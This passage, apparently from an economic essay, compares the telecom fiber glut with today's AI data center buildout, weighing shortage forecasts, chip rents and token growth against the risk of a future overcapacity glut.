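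Carriers also knew that fast service would satisfy customers, but not how much of it they would use. AI developers can count how much customers use today, but can't tell from those counts when a hospital will stop checking the results. The AI forecasts also pass a simple arithmetic test that the telecom forecast failed. The projected American data centers would cost roughly $1.3 trillion a year, about a tenth of what American employers pay in wages. Customers around the world could plausibly spend that much if models became reliable enough to do a large share of office work.

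In both telecom and AI, the people with the best information have had reasons to keep it private. Engineers at large carriers knew how fast traffic was growing, and an investor would have learned more from one large carrier's traffic records than from every published forecast. AI developers and their customers know how often models fail on real work. Public measures of AI can also be far too optimistic, as Naam found.

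Efficiency gains helped cause the fiber glut because new equipment let every carrier add capacity without laying more cable. Better software and fewer retries could help cause a similar glut in AI computing by letting existing data centers handle more work. So far, demand has grown quickly enough to absorb these gains. If demand growth slowed, every data center would have spare capacity at about the same time.

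The AI buildout fits Barbarino and Jovanovic's model better than the fiber buildout did, because AI chips are busy. Each new data center has found customers, which makes the next one look safer, but nobody can observe the limit of demand before reaching it. In the model, the industry overshoots by at most one year's construction. Real companies have signed leases and orders that run for many years, so they could overshoot by much more.

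### Shortage now, glut later

In *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, MacCarthy (2026) accepts that data centers are scarce today but expects the shortage to be temporary. MacCarthy thinks investors are again putting more into facilities than customers will support, as they did with railroads and internet networks. The buildout is so large that a contraction would probably damage the whole economy. According to MacCarthy, the US government has few ways to prevent this, but it can keep electricity customers from paying for power lines that data centers no longer need.

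The strongest evidence against the comparison with fiber is the present shortage of data center capacity. MacCarthy cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that demand will exceed new supply in each of the next two years.

| Year | Demand | New supply | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 56 GW | 51 GW | 5 GW |
| 2028 | 86 GW | 68 GW | 18 GW |

Use of AI is also growing very fast. The number of tokens (the small pieces of text and other data that models process) that Google handled rose about 330-fold between May 2024 and May 2026, or about 18-fold a year. WorldCom's false claim about the internet implied slower growth of nearly 13-fold a year. But token counts measure volume, not what customers pay, and the telecom industry's mistake began when it assumed that two years of extraordinary growth would continue far into the future.

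A forecast of scarcity is weak evidence by itself. During the telecom bust, eWeek reported that a consulting firm had called the glut largely a myth and found that 63% of the major intercity routes it studied were at or near capacity. In 2002, the fiber maker OFS Fitel predicted a shortage by winter. It assumed that peak traffic was ten times the average, which would use 107% of capacity. Merrill Lynch thought peak traffic was only five or six times the average, which would leave more than a third of capacity free.

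Prices are a better guide to scarcity than suppliers' forecasts. Telecom suppliers were predicting a shortage while lease prices fell by 70%, whereas AI chip rents have risen this year even as builders have added capacity. The AI shortage is therefore real, but telecom also had a real shortage earlier, in 1997, when some networks could not get equipment and connections fast enough to keep up with traffic. Carriers then added capacity rapidly over the next two years, which made the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days more believable.

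Today's shortage is much stronger evidence of demand for data centers opening this winter than for those opening in 2028. If demand reached Morgan Stanley's 2027 forecast a year late, the 18 GW shortfall forecast for 2028 would become a surplus of 12 GW. For that to happen, customers would only have to take a year longer than expected to trust AI with more of their work.
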